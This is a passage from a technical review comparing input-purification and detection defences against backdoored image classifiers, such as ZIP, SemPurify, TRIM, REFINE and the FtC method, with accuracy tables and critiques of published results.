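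In 2022, Do and colleagues compared Februus with their own filters. They replaced Februus's generative network with a standard inpainting routine from OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and tuned the settings on one attack. On CIFAR-10, BadNet+, which uses patches as triggers, still succeeded 12.63 percent of the time, image-BI+, which uses faint photographs, 92.67 percent, and WaNet 98.70 percent.

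The simpler inpainting can't be the main reason for the failures on whole-image triggers. Any inpainting method would leave most of such a trigger in place, because most of it lies outside the deleted area. The limited tuning may have contributed to other poor results, such as the 96.24 percent attack success rate for BadNet+ on MNIST.

Februus also badly damaged clean pictures. For the BadNet+ classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 49 points on clean pictures but was only 20 points below normal on triggered ones. This is because the heatmap highlights the patch if there is one, so Februus leaves the object intact. In a clean picture, the heatmap highlights the object itself, and Februus deletes what the classifier needs to recognize it. Better inpainting might reduce this damage, but it would have to reconstruct the object from the background.

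BDMAE, another repair method, doesn't need gradients. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. BDMAE hides different parts in turn and looks for places where the filled-in version differs from the original or gets a different label. It then replaces the suspicious area.

This works very well on small patches. In the GTSRB test by Yu and colleagues, BDMAE restored the right label to 97.72 percent of pictures with a BadNets patch and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the faint cartoon trigger still succeeded on 98.20 percent of pictures. Visual similarity would be a misleading guide to whether a trigger has been removed. By two standard measures, BDMAE's output was closer to the originals than that of any other method in most settings, partly because it often left the trigger in place.

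### Matching the noise to the trigger

SampDetox handles faint and conspicuous triggers in separate stages. For faint triggers, it adds weak noise to the whole image and removes the noise with a diffusion model. It then locates conspicuous triggers by measuring the structural similarity of different areas before and after this treatment, adds stronger noise there, and restores the image again.

Noise hides small changes more easily than large ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a trigger that changes a pixel by 0.05 is hard to distinguish from it, while a patch that changes a pixel by 0.7 still stands out.

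This reasoning applies to individual pixels, but a classifier can combine weak evidence from the whole picture. If every value carries part of a fixed pattern, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of values, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. A 256 by 256 picture has 64 times as many values as a 32 by 32 picture, so the same faint pattern can stand out eight times as clearly against the noise.

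That may explain a difference in the results. SampDetox reduced Blended's success to 0.72 percent on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 but left it at 97.71 percent on Imagenette. DataElixir failed in the same way. ZIP and SemPurify reduced Blended's success on Imagenette to 4.58 and 0.28 percent. Both blur the picture first, which averages neighbouring pixels and cancels much of a random pattern.

SampDetox also reduced clean accuracy on GTSRB from 98 to 52 percent. Ahlers and colleagues note that it requires a diffusion model for the type of image being filtered. Yu and colleagues allowed no clean images from the task, so their diffusion model may have been poorly suited to traffic signs.

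BDFirewall, from 2025, uses three levels of detection to choose how to treat each triggered picture. It needs clean pictures to set its detection thresholds. According to Ahlers and colleagues, the defender must also have a diffusion model for the task and train a U-Net. Neither group included BDFirewall in its comparison, so its accuracy and running time can't be compared with those of the other methods here.

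### Testing each region against the classifier

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, tests whether removing a region changes the classifier's answer. It needs only the predicted labels and works as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general tool for dividing pictures into regions, proposes candidates. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since it probably belongs to the main object or the background.
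2. TRIM fills in one candidate region at a time and sends the altered picture to the classifier.
3. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious.
4. It returns to the original picture, fills in all the suspicious regions together, and accepts the classifier's label for the result.

TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. If a new region's description closely matches a stored one, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 pictures, it needed to test only 10 percent of the regions in CIFAR-10 pictures and 28 percent of those in ImageNet-10 pictures.

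On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average attack success from 98 to 3.77 percent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92 to 86 percent. It was least effective against Input-Aware, where 16.34 percent of triggered pictures still got the attacker's label. Input-Aware gives every picture a different trigger, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy think makes the triggers harder to isolate and stored regions less useful.

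They also report a low success rate, 6.13 percent, for a blended trigger. This is surprising for a method that ignores large regions, but the trigger was apparently only 3 by 3 pixels, like the others in that comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle the whole-picture blends that defeated Februus and BDMAE.

Two triggers in one picture can also defeat the test in step 3. If either trigger alone produces the target class, removing one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM may mark neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge the problem, but two-trigger attacks succeeded only 3.45 percent of the time in their experiment.

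TRIM's sensitivity to its settings is a more practical concern. TRIM reuses one region's verdict for another when their similarity exceeds a threshold, normally 0.90. In a separate test on ImageNet-10, clean accuracy was 79 percent without a defence, 73 percent with a threshold of 0.95, 62 percent at 0.90 and 25 percent at 0.80. At a low threshold, harmless regions probably match stored triggers, and TRIM erases them. These figures contradict Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's claim that the method is robust across a wide range of settings. A defender would want some labelled clean pictures to choose the threshold, although TRIM itself uses none.

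The running time is also uncertain. Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds to fill one region, and an ImageNet-10 picture has about 50 candidate regions. Filling them one after another would take nearly five minutes, or more than a minute once the store of verdicts is full. The reported average of about 7 seconds per picture must therefore depend on some faster procedure. OpenCV's routine takes 0.02 seconds per region and would cut the total to a few seconds, including the classifier queries. A customer of a remote service would also pay for each query.

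### Accuracy and running time

The table gives Yu and colleagues' averages over their five attacks. Each group of three numbers is clean accuracy, attack success rate and recovery accuracy, in percent. They measured the times on 50 Imagenette pictures with an NVIDIA A100 data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1 | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9 | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8 | – |
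| ShrinkPad | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 | 12.21 |
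| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 | 0.51 |

SemPurify has the best recovery accuracy on all three datasets and takes half as long as ZIP, but it needs the most graphics memory, about 5.8 gigabytes compared with 1.6 for ZIP. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres while SemPurify processes one picture, and more than 200 metres while DataElixir does. These distances are based on timings from an A100, and the computer in a car would probably be slower.

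SemPurify's own designers reported these results, and other groups got very different figures for the same rival methods. With ZIP on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues recovered the right label for 82 percent of pictures with a BadNets patch, while Ahlers and colleagues recovered it for 27 percent. On Imagenette (also called ImageNet-10), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that Blended still succeeded 88 percent of the time after ZIP, compared with 5 percent in the test by Yu and colleagues. Differences in the triggers or in ZIP's settings may account for much of this. Until an independent group tests all these methods under the same conditions, a difference of a few percentage points is not a good reason to choose one over another.

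Not training the filter clearly reduces clean accuracy on traffic signs. SemPurify, whose generator was not trained on GTSRB, lowered clean accuracy on that dataset by 7 points on average, and by 16 for the WaNet classifier. AIF, which was trained on GTSRB, lowered it by at most 0.13 points in the 2022 tests, though against different versions of the attacks.

### Correcting the classifier's internal activity

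FIRE, the method of Ahlers and colleagues for pictures that a detector has flagged, corrects the numbers that represent a picture inside the classifier. It assumes that the trigger shifts these numbers in roughly the same direction for every picture. At a given layer, it estimates the shift as

b = ½ · (average of flagged pictures − average of clean pictures) + ½ · (average of flagged pictures − average of their altered copies)

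The first difference cancels much of what is specific to each picture and leaves what the flagged pictures share. For the second difference, FIRE blurs the flagged pictures and changes their colours. If this damages the trigger more than the object, the difference is mainly the trigger's effect.

FIRE then subtracts b from the numbers for the current picture and lets the remaining layers compute a label. It tries five places in the network, from the first layers to the last, and returns the first label that differs from the original. If none differs, it keeps the original label.

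The right place to apply the correction depends on the attack. Ahlers and colleagues first tested the correction with known triggers and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, correcting at the first place recovered the right label for 13 percent of images, while correcting at the third recovered it for 90 percent. Input-Aware required correction at the last place, which recovered the right label for 88 percent of images, compared with 22 percent at the fourth.

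In use, FIRE has no such pairs and starts with a poor estimate. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller network, it correctly labeled between 4 and 29 percent of pictures that arrived first, compared with 64 to 86 percent by the tenth. An attacker who needs only one success therefore has the best chance at the start. Using ShrinkPad to make the altered copies raises accuracy on the first picture to between 27 and 79 percent, the same as with ShrinkPad alone.

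More flagged pictures do not always improve the estimate. On GTSRB, accuracy on the Input-Aware attack fell from 71 percent for the first picture to 62 percent for the tenth, and accuracy on the WaNet attack had reached only 42 percent by the tenth. Ahlers and colleagues say that backdoors with several objectives may require several shifts, which they leave to future work.

False alarms from the detector slightly reduce accuracy on triggered pictures. When one in five flagged pictures was clean, accuracy on the tenth triggered picture fell by 4 points on average. Ahlers and colleagues do not report what happens to the clean pictures flagged by mistake. Since FIRE looks for a label different from the original, it could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

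### Choosing by access, data and time

The table compares the methods by what they require. "None" under access means the defender can alter the picture without access to the classifier, and a dash means no comparable time is available. JPEG and ShrinkPad are fast enough for almost any application, while the diffusion methods suit cases where a delay is acceptable, such as the review of uploaded documents.

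| Method | Access to the classifier | Data or models needed | Seconds per picture | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | None | None | Very low | Patches and compression-resistant triggers survive |
| ShrinkPad | None | None | 0.003 to 0.005 | Large accuracy loss, or a trigger that tolerates resizing |
| ZIP | None | Diffusion model | 1.0 to 1.5 | Large patches survive and clean accuracy falls |
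| SemPurify | None | Tagging and text-to-image models | 0.5 | Accuracy loss on unusual kinds of picture |
| SampDetox | None | Diffusion model suited to the task | 12 | Faint noise survives in large pictures |
| DataElixir | Labels | Diffusion model | 15 | Missed triggers pass unchanged |
| BDMAE | Labels | Masked autoencoder | 0.2 | Whole-picture triggers survive |
| TRIM | Labels, many per picture | Segmentation and inpainting tools | About 7 reported | Wrong settings erase harmless regions |
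| Februus | Gradients | Inpainting tool | – | Whole-picture triggers survive and clean objects disappear |
| BDFirewall | – | Clean pictures, a diffusion model and a trained U-Net | – | Depends on correct detection |
| FIRE | Internal activity | Trigger detector and about 10 to 100 clean pictures | 0.01 to 0.03 | Poor accuracy on the first triggered pictures |

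## Measuring and reducing the loss of accuracy on clean inputs

A filter alters every picture, so the classifier gets some clean pictures wrong that it would otherwise get right. This loss of accuracy occurs even if the classifier has no backdoor. With the filters of Do and colleagues, it ranges from zero on traffic signs to 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Training the filter for longer can reduce it. REFINE, a defence from 2025, keeps the loss small by changing which class each output of the classifier stands for.

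### Losses on four datasets

The table gives the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for each of the three filters. Each range covers six classifiers, five with backdoors and one without. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Dataset | IF | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.10 to 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.03 to 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.55 | −0.16 to 0.13 |
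| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.21 to 4.76 | 6.43 to 7.97 | 4.30 to 5.60 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.23 to 4.21 | 3.20 to 4.63 | 3.71 to 6.46 |

On CIFAR-10, AIF lost about 2.5 points less clean accuracy than VIF on average, but on CelebA it lost more than VIF on five of the six classifiers. IF usually lost the least on these two datasets, but it protected much less well against image-BI+, which still succeeded on 59 percent of triggered pictures on CelebA.

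### From percentage points to errors

A drop in accuracy is easier to judge against the classifier's error rate without a filter. The honest CIFAR-10 classifier gets 5.3 percent of clean pictures wrong without a filter and 13.1 percent wrong with VIF, about two and a half times as many. With AIF the error rate is 10.0 percent. On GTSRB, VIF lowers the honest classifier's accuracy by only 0.18 points, but that raises the number of mistakes from about 14 to 21 in 3,804 pictures. The CelebA classifier is wrong about 21 percent of the time without a filter, and VIF increases its errors by less than a fifth.

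The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. On CelebA, AIF changed the honest classifier's label for 20.24 percent of clean faces, but accuracy fell by only 4.95 points because some changes corrected a mistake and others replaced one wrong label with another. Up to one face in eight may have gone from a right label to a wrong one. This matters if someone relies on the label of a particular picture, or if a defence such as FtC treats every changed label as a warning.

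Filtering lowers accuracy on clean pictures and raises it only on triggered ones, so its overall effect depends on how many incoming pictures carry a trigger. For image-BI+ on CIFAR-10, the unfiltered classifier classifies only 10 percent of triggered pictures correctly, namely those that really belong to the target class. AIF raises this to 88 percent but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 5.23 points. If all errors are equally bad, AIF reduces their total only when more than about 6 percent of incoming pictures carry a trigger. For VIF, the threshold is about 10 percent.

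Triggers are probably much rarer than that in most applications, so a filter is justified only if the errors an attacker causes are more harmful than ordinary ones. If one picture in 1,000 carries a trigger, an error on a triggered picture has to be about 67 times as harmful as an ordinary error for AIF to be worthwhile.

Measuring the loss of accuracy takes many clean pictures that the defender did not use for training. For VIF on the honest CIFAR-10 classifier, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.2 points with 3,000 test pictures. With 300, it would be almost 4 points, which is half the loss.

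### Why varied pictures lose more

Do and colleagues call CIFAR-10 and CelebA more diverse than the other two datasets, but they don't investigate why diversity increases the loss. GTSRB and CIFAR-10 make a good comparison because their pictures are the same size, their filters have the same layout, and their training sets are similar in size (8,826 and 7,000 pictures). Yet VIF lost at most 0.55 points of accuracy on GTSRB and at least 6.43 on CIFAR-10.

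The likely reason is that a filter must keep more information to make a CIFAR-10 class recognisable than a traffic sign class. All signs of one class share a printed design, so once the filter has learned the 43 designs, it needs little more than the position, size and lighting to rebuild a sign. The dogs in CIFAR-10 differ in breed, pose, colour and background, so describing one takes more information. VIF applies the same penalty per nat on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 this removes more of the detail that identifies the class.

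Compression is only part of the explanation, because IF has no penalty on information and still lost 3.34 points on the honest CIFAR-10 classifier. Its autoencoder must learn to rebuild a much wider range of pictures from about the same number of examples. VIF lost 7.81 points on that classifier, so a little over half of its loss came with the compression. Lowering λ2 reduces that part but, as in the earlier experiments, tends to let more triggers through.

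CelebA differs in that its classes depend on small facial details, and the classifier is often unsure even without a filter. A slight blur can then change the label, which would explain why so many labels changed there.

### Training with fewer pictures

Do and colleagues also trained their filters on between 5 and 100 percent of the 7,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them against the Input-Aware attack. In one series they kept the number of passes at 600, so smaller sets gave fewer updates. A set of 350 pictures fills only three batches, which gave about 1,800 updates instead of the full set's 33,000. In the other series they kept the number of updates the same, which took about 12,000 passes over 350 pictures.

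The figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better.

| Pictures | Training length | Clean-accuracy drop: VIF | AIF | Attack success rate: VIF | AIF | Recovery drop: VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | full | 7.67 | 5.28 | 3.07 | 5.30 | 12.38 | 11.87 |
| 1,400 | 600 passes | 12.13 | 11.70 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 17.37 | 17.03 |
| 350 | 600 passes | 27.80 | 26.13 | 5.67 | 4.00 | 32.30 | 30.40 |
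| 1,400 | same updates | 8.97 | 6.17 | 3.70 | 4.56 | 14.73 | 12.57 |
| 350 | same updates | 11.27 | 7.83 | 4.67 | 12.96 | 17.87 | 19.93 |

When a filter is trained on few images, most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from stopping training too early. With 350 images, VIF lost 27.8 points after 600 passes but only 11.3 after the full number of updates. A defender with a small set should therefore fix the number of updates and make as many passes over the images as that requires.

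The attack rarely succeeded against the undertrained filters, because a filter that can't yet rebuild fine detail can't rebuild the trigger. Shorter training improved IF. With 4,200 pictures and 600 passes, it lost no more clean accuracy than usual, and its recovery drop was 15.10 points instead of 18.96. With the same pictures and the full number of updates, the recovery drop was 18.03, so the gain came from stopping earlier, which apparently works as a crude form of compression.

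After full training on 350 pictures, AIF lost less clean accuracy than VIF but gave less protection. The attack succeeded on 12.96 percent of triggered pictures, more than double the 5.30 percent when AIF had all the data. Do and colleagues understate the change when they call the increase slight and the result acceptable. However, the rate was 9.04 percent with 4,200 pictures and only 4.56 percent with 1,400, so chance differences between training runs may account for several percentage points. VIF's rate stayed below 5 percent throughout this series, which makes it the safer choice for a defender with very few pictures, at least against this attack.

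### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues, who developed REFINE, argue that methods that transform the picture but keep the classifier's labels fixed cannot avoid a trade-off between protection and clean accuracy. They reason that the features of the trigger and the object are closely entangled in the picture, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to alter both. A stronger transformation therefore removes more triggers but also damages more clean pictures.

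They illustrate this with ShrinkPad and BDMAE on a CIFAR-10 classifier backdoored with a BadNets patch. As they widened the border around ShrinkPad's shrunken picture, or increased the share of the picture that BDMAE hides and rebuilds, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy fell together. They also plotted the classifier's internal features using t-SNE, which draws similar items close together on a flat map. Stronger transformations moved the features of clean pictures further from their original position. The accuracy curves are better evidence than the maps, since t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

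Neither of these methods learns from the classifier's errors. Among filters that do, one that keeps more clean accuracy doesn't always protect less. On CIFAR-10, AIF lost less clean accuracy than VIF, and four of the five attacks also succeeded less often against AIF. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off within each of two methods, but it doesn't rule out a better filter that improves both protection and accuracy.

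Chen and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. In the notation used here, with C for the classifier and F for the filter, it is

average of ‖C(x) − C(F(x))‖ ≤ 2α · √K · W

The left side is the average change in the classifier's probabilities when the filter is added. K is the number of classes, and α is a factor that grows as the filtered picture depends more closely on the original. W is the Wasserstein distance between the classifier's features before and after filtering, which is the minimum average distance the features must be moved to turn one set into the other.

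The defence works on a triggered picture only if it changes the prediction, so the left side must be large, which means W must be large too. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing methods are ineffective because they keep the features close to their original values to preserve accuracy.

The conclusion does not follow, because clean and triggered pictures have separate values of W and the theorem does not connect them. An ideal filter would return clean pictures unchanged and remove every trigger. W would be zero for the clean pictures and large for the triggered ones, because their features would move from the target class back to the true classes. The inequality permits both values, so it does not rule out a filter that moves triggered pictures far and clean ones hardly at all.

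Experiments are needed to tell whether a defender can build such a filter without knowing the trigger, and the answer depends on the trigger. On CIFAR-10, IF came fairly close when the trigger was random noise but failed when it was a faint photograph. That failure is consistent with the claim about entangled features, but the theorem provides no further evidence for that claim.

The inequality as printed is also false. Suppose there are only two pictures, a cat and a dog, which are equally common, and the filter swaps them. Filtering leaves the distribution of features unchanged, so W is zero. The factor α is 2, so the right side is also zero, even though every prediction has changed. The error in the proof is that a later step treats the two classes whose probabilities rise and fall the most as fixed, when they can differ for every pair of pictures.

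A similar statement does hold if we replace W with the average distance between each picture's features before and after filtering. It shows only that a filter must move a triggered picture's features to change its label, and it sets no minimum on the damage to clean pictures.

### How REFINE works

REFINE does not need the theorem to be true. It adapts model reprogramming, a technique for using a finished network on a new task by altering its inputs and reinterpreting its outputs. Training has five steps:

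1. Choose a random one-to-one remapping of the labels in which no label keeps its meaning. For example, the output "ship" might now stand for "dog".
2. Take a batch of clean pictures and let the unchanged classifier label them. These labels serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.
3. Run the same pictures through a U-Net, then through the classifier, and remap the classifier's outputs.
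4. Compute the classification loss between the remapped outputs and the labels from step 2, and add a contrastive loss.
5. Adjust the U-Net to lower the total, leaving the classifier and the remapping as they are.

At run time, each picture passes through the U-Net, the classifier and then the remapping. For a picture of a dog to end up labelled "dog", the U-Net has to turn it into something the classifier labels "ship", which the remapping then changes to "dog". The U-Net's output does not have to look like a ship, or like anything a person would recognise.

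REFINE's label remapping prevents the failure of layout D, the version of VIF whose skip connections let the whole picture bypass the compression. REFINE's U-Net also has skip connections, but if it copied a picture of a dog, the classifier would label the copy "dog" and the remapping would change that to a different label.

The contrastive loss pulls together the transformed pictures that share a label and pushes the others apart. For picture i and another picture p with the same label, it is

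−log( exp(s(i, p) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i, a) / τ) )

Here s is the similarity of two transformed pictures, measured by their dot product, and the sum runs over every other picture a in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the batch contains one other dog and one cat, and τ is 0.1. If both are equally similar to the first dog, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the similarities are 0.6 for the other dog and 0.4 for the cat, the loss falls to 0.13.

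### REFINE's results

Chen and colleagues tested seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The table averages their figures over the seven attacks. The BTI-DBF row is for that method's purifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean-accuracy drop | Attack success rate | ImageNet subset: clean-accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 6.2 | 26.7 | 3.6 | 33.0 |
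| BDMAE | 1.9 | 43.8 | 11.9 | 54.8 |
| ZIP | 10.5 | 46.2 | 6.4 | 56.1 |
| BTI-DBF | 2.5 | 31.5 | −0.3 | 54.0 |
| REFINE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

REFINE is the only method here that worked against every attack, and no attack succeeded on more than 2.71 percent of pictures. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 to 3.0 points. On the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy rose for only three of the seven classifiers and fell by 4.53 points for the PhysicalBA classifier, although Chen and colleagues write that accuracy improves on this subset.

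Removing the method's contrastive loss lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and the attacks still mostly failed. Removing the remapping raised clean accuracy slightly, but six of the seven attacks then succeeded on 63 to nearly 100 percent of triggered pictures.

Chen and colleagues take the second result as evidence that fixed labels cause the trade-off. Copying through the skip connections, as in layout D, is a simpler explanation. VIF and AIF keep the labels fixed and still stop most attacks, because their layouts or their training make copying less likely.

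A more serious problem is that the remapping can lower the attack success rate without removing the trigger. Suppose the trigger survives the U-Net and still makes the classifier output the attacker's target class, "cat". If the defender's remapping turns "cat" into "truck", a triggered picture of a dog is labelled "truck". The attack counts as a failure because the label isn't "cat", but every triggered picture that isn't of a truck still gets the wrong label.

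Recovery accuracy would show this, but Chen and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success, although they say they aim to get the correct result for every picture. The U-Net changes pictures so much that it may well destroy most triggers, but tests of REFINE should still measure recovery accuracy and count how many triggered pictures receive the label that now represents the target class.

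### Attackers who know about REFINE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works but can't predict the defender's random remapping. This attacker picks a remapping, simulates REFINE with it, and fine-tunes the backdoored classifier so that REFINE's training loss is already low. When the defender trained a U-Net with a different remapping, the attack succeeded on about 1 percent of pictures in both datasets. The fine-tuning also reduced the classifier's own clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.74 to 84.53 percent, which might deter a buyer.

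The test is limited because the attacker's loss does not reward triggers for surviving the U-Net. The secret remapping also hides less than it seems to. Ten labels allow more than 1.3 million remappings that change every label, but an attacker with one target needs to know only which of nine outputs now stands for it. An attacker with a different trigger for each class could try them in turn, provided the triggers survive the U-Net.

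### What REFINE requires

REFINE needs a large set of clean pictures. When Chen and colleagues tested it against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points with all the data, 4.5 points with 40 percent of it and 8.4 points with 20 percent, which they describe as a slight decline. The percentages probably refer to the 50,000 training pictures, in which case 20 percent is 10,000 pictures. VIF was trained on 7,000 and lost no more than 8 points, so much of REFINE's advantage in clean accuracy may come from having more data. Chen and colleagues don't mention adding training passes to compensate for the smaller sets, so some of REFINE's loss with them may come from too few updates, as with VIF and AIF.

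Results with a vision transformer also suggest that data is important. The transformer reached only about 67 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding REFINE raised its clean accuracy by 4 to 13 points. A filter that only cleaned images would be unlikely to do that, so the U-Net had probably learned part of the classification task.

The pictures used to train the U-Net don't need labels, but they must be free of triggers. Otherwise, the classifier would label a triggered picture as the target class, and the U-Net would learn to reproduce that answer.

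Yu and colleagues object that REFINE relies heavily on clean pictures from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, which defenders without access to the model rarely have. Chen and colleagues had tried pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and the patch succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. This result only partly answers the objection, because CINIC-10 includes pictures from CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they left those out.

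Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training for CIFAR-10 took 37 minutes on one RTX 3090 GPU, and classifying 10,000 images took 6.3 seconds.

Training the U-Net normally requires gradients from the classifier. A remote service that returns only a confidence score for each class doesn't provide them, so Chen and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate those scores, then trained the U-Net using the substitute's gradients and applied it to the real service. Clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points, and each of the seven attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time.

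For six of the seven attacks, the substitute had hardly inherited the backdoor, with attack success rates between 1.1 and 4.3 percent before any filtering. It was also 2.4 to 3.6 points more accurate on clean pictures than the service with REFINE in front of it. A customer whose contract permits it might therefore do better to use the substitute instead of the service. The exception was WaNet, whose warp still worked on 99.84 percent of pictures in the substitute. With REFINE, it worked on 3.37 percent in the substitute and 0.04 percent in the real service.

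## Comparing the predictions with and without the filter

To avoid the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, Do and colleagues also propose Filtering-then-Contrasting (FtC), which uses the filter only to check the classifier's original answer:

1. Classify the picture as it arrived.
2. Filter the picture and classify the filtered version.
3. If the two labels agree, return that label.
4. If they differ, treat the picture as triggered and reject it.

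The filter can be VIF or AIF, trained as before. FtC has no threshold to set, but the classifier runs twice for every picture.

A working trigger produces the target class in step 1. If the filter breaks the trigger, step 2 usually gives a different label and FtC rejects the picture. This works even if the filter doesn't restore the picture. Suppose a trigger makes the classifier label a dog as a cat, and the filter blurs the dog so badly that the classifier labels it as a horse. Filtering alone would return "horse", while FtC rejects the picture because the two labels differ. This makes FtC useful against large triggers, which hide too much of a picture for any filter to restore.

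FtC's false-positive rate is the share of clean pictures it rejects because filtering changes their label. Its false-negative rate is the share of triggered pictures it accepts because their label stays the same. For single-target attacks, the false-negative rate excludes pictures whose true class is the target class, as the attack success rate does.

### Error rates on four datasets

The table gives the ranges, in percent, that Do and colleagues measured in 2022. The false-positive ranges cover five backdoored classifiers and one without a backdoor, and the false-negative ranges cover the five single-target attacks.

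| Dataset | False positives: VIF | AIF | False negatives: VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 2.84 | 0.11 to 4.17 |
| GTSRB | 0.45 to 1.31 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.00 to 12.63 | 0.00 to 7.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.63 to 12.30 | 7.93 to 8.87 | 1.26 to 10.89 | 0.89 to 5.93 |
| CelebA | 16.37 to 18.90 | 16.54 to 20.95 | 8.34 to 14.30 | 7.71 to 18.65 |

FtC misses a trigger mainly when it survives filtering, so the false-negative rates are close to the attack success rates of the filters alone. With the plain filter IF, FtC missed 37 percent of image-BI+ pictures on CIFAR-10 and 53 percent on GTSRB.

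Do and colleagues also describe the false-positive rates as close to the clean-accuracy drops on every dataset except CelebA, but they aren't close on CIFAR-10. There, AIF lowered the honest classifier's accuracy by 4.67 points, while FtC with AIF rejected 8.63 percent of the clean pictures. The false-positive rate can't be lower than the drop and is usually higher, because it counts every changed label, while the drop is a net figure.

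On CelebA, FtC rejects about one clean face in five or six. The classifier is right only about 79 percent of the time on this dataset, and it had already misclassified many of the rejected faces. For the honest classifier with AIF, the published rates imply that between 38 and 76 percent of the rejected faces were misclassified. Some of these rejections are therefore useful, but they reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than an attack.

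### An example with 10,000 pictures

Suppose 10,000 pictures arrive and 1 percent carry an Input-Aware trigger. On CIFAR-10, FtC with AIF has a false-positive rate of 8.27 percent and a false-negative rate of 5.93 percent against this attack. At those rates, it would reject about 819 of the 9,900 clean pictures and 94 of the 100 triggered ones. Only about one in ten of the 913 rejected pictures would carry the trigger.

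This share depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Pictures with a trigger | Clean pictures rejected | Triggered pictures rejected | Triggered pictures accepted | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 744 | 941 | 59 | 56% |
| 1% | 819 | 94 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 826 | 9 | 1 | 1% |

With no attacks, FtC would still reject 827 pictures. The classifier's task matters as much as the rate of attacks. On GTSRB, the same defence against the same attack wrongly rejects 0.47 percent of clean pictures and misses 0.40 percent of triggered ones. If 1 percent of pictures were triggered, FtC would reject 47 clean pictures and nearly all the triggered ones, so about two thirds of the rejected pictures would be triggered.

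### What happens to the lost accuracy

An accepted picture always keeps its original label, because FtC accepts it only if the filtered version gets the same one. Do and colleagues conclude that false positives affect throughput but not accuracy, and they recommend FtC where accuracy matters more than throughput.

But FtC never gives more correct answers than the filter alone, because when the filtered picture gets the wrong label, FtC either rejects the picture or returns the same wrong label. The following table divides the 10,000 pictures from the example by outcome, assuming that no triggered picture belongs to the target class.

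| Defence | Clean: right | Clean: wrong | Clean: rejected | Triggered: right | Triggered: wrong | Triggered: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,362 | 538 | 0 | about 1 | about 99 | 0 |
| AIF | 8,840 | 1,060 | 0 | about 80 | about 20 | 0 |
| FtC with AIF | 8,690 to 8,840 | 240 to 390 | 819 | about 0 | about 6 | 94 |

The published rates give only a range for FtC's numbers, since they don't show how many rejected pictures the filter had corrected. At either end of the range, FtC makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures than the undefended classifier does, because a label that stays the same after filtering is more likely to be right. However, FtC gives no answer for 819 clean pictures. Whether that is better than 1,060 wrong answers depends on what the system does with a rejected picture.

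REFINE, the defence that remaps the classifier's labels, might suit FtC well, because its U-Net learns to reproduce the classifier's own labels on clean pictures, and FtC needs that agreement. When a trigger survives, REFINE can turn the attacker's label into a different wrong label. FtC would catch this error and reject the picture, because the unfiltered classifier would still return the attacker's label. The combination would need testing, since REFINE may disagree with the classifier on more clean pictures than its small accuracy loss suggests.

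### Handling a rejected picture

Do and colleagues simply discard rejected pictures. A real service has several other options.

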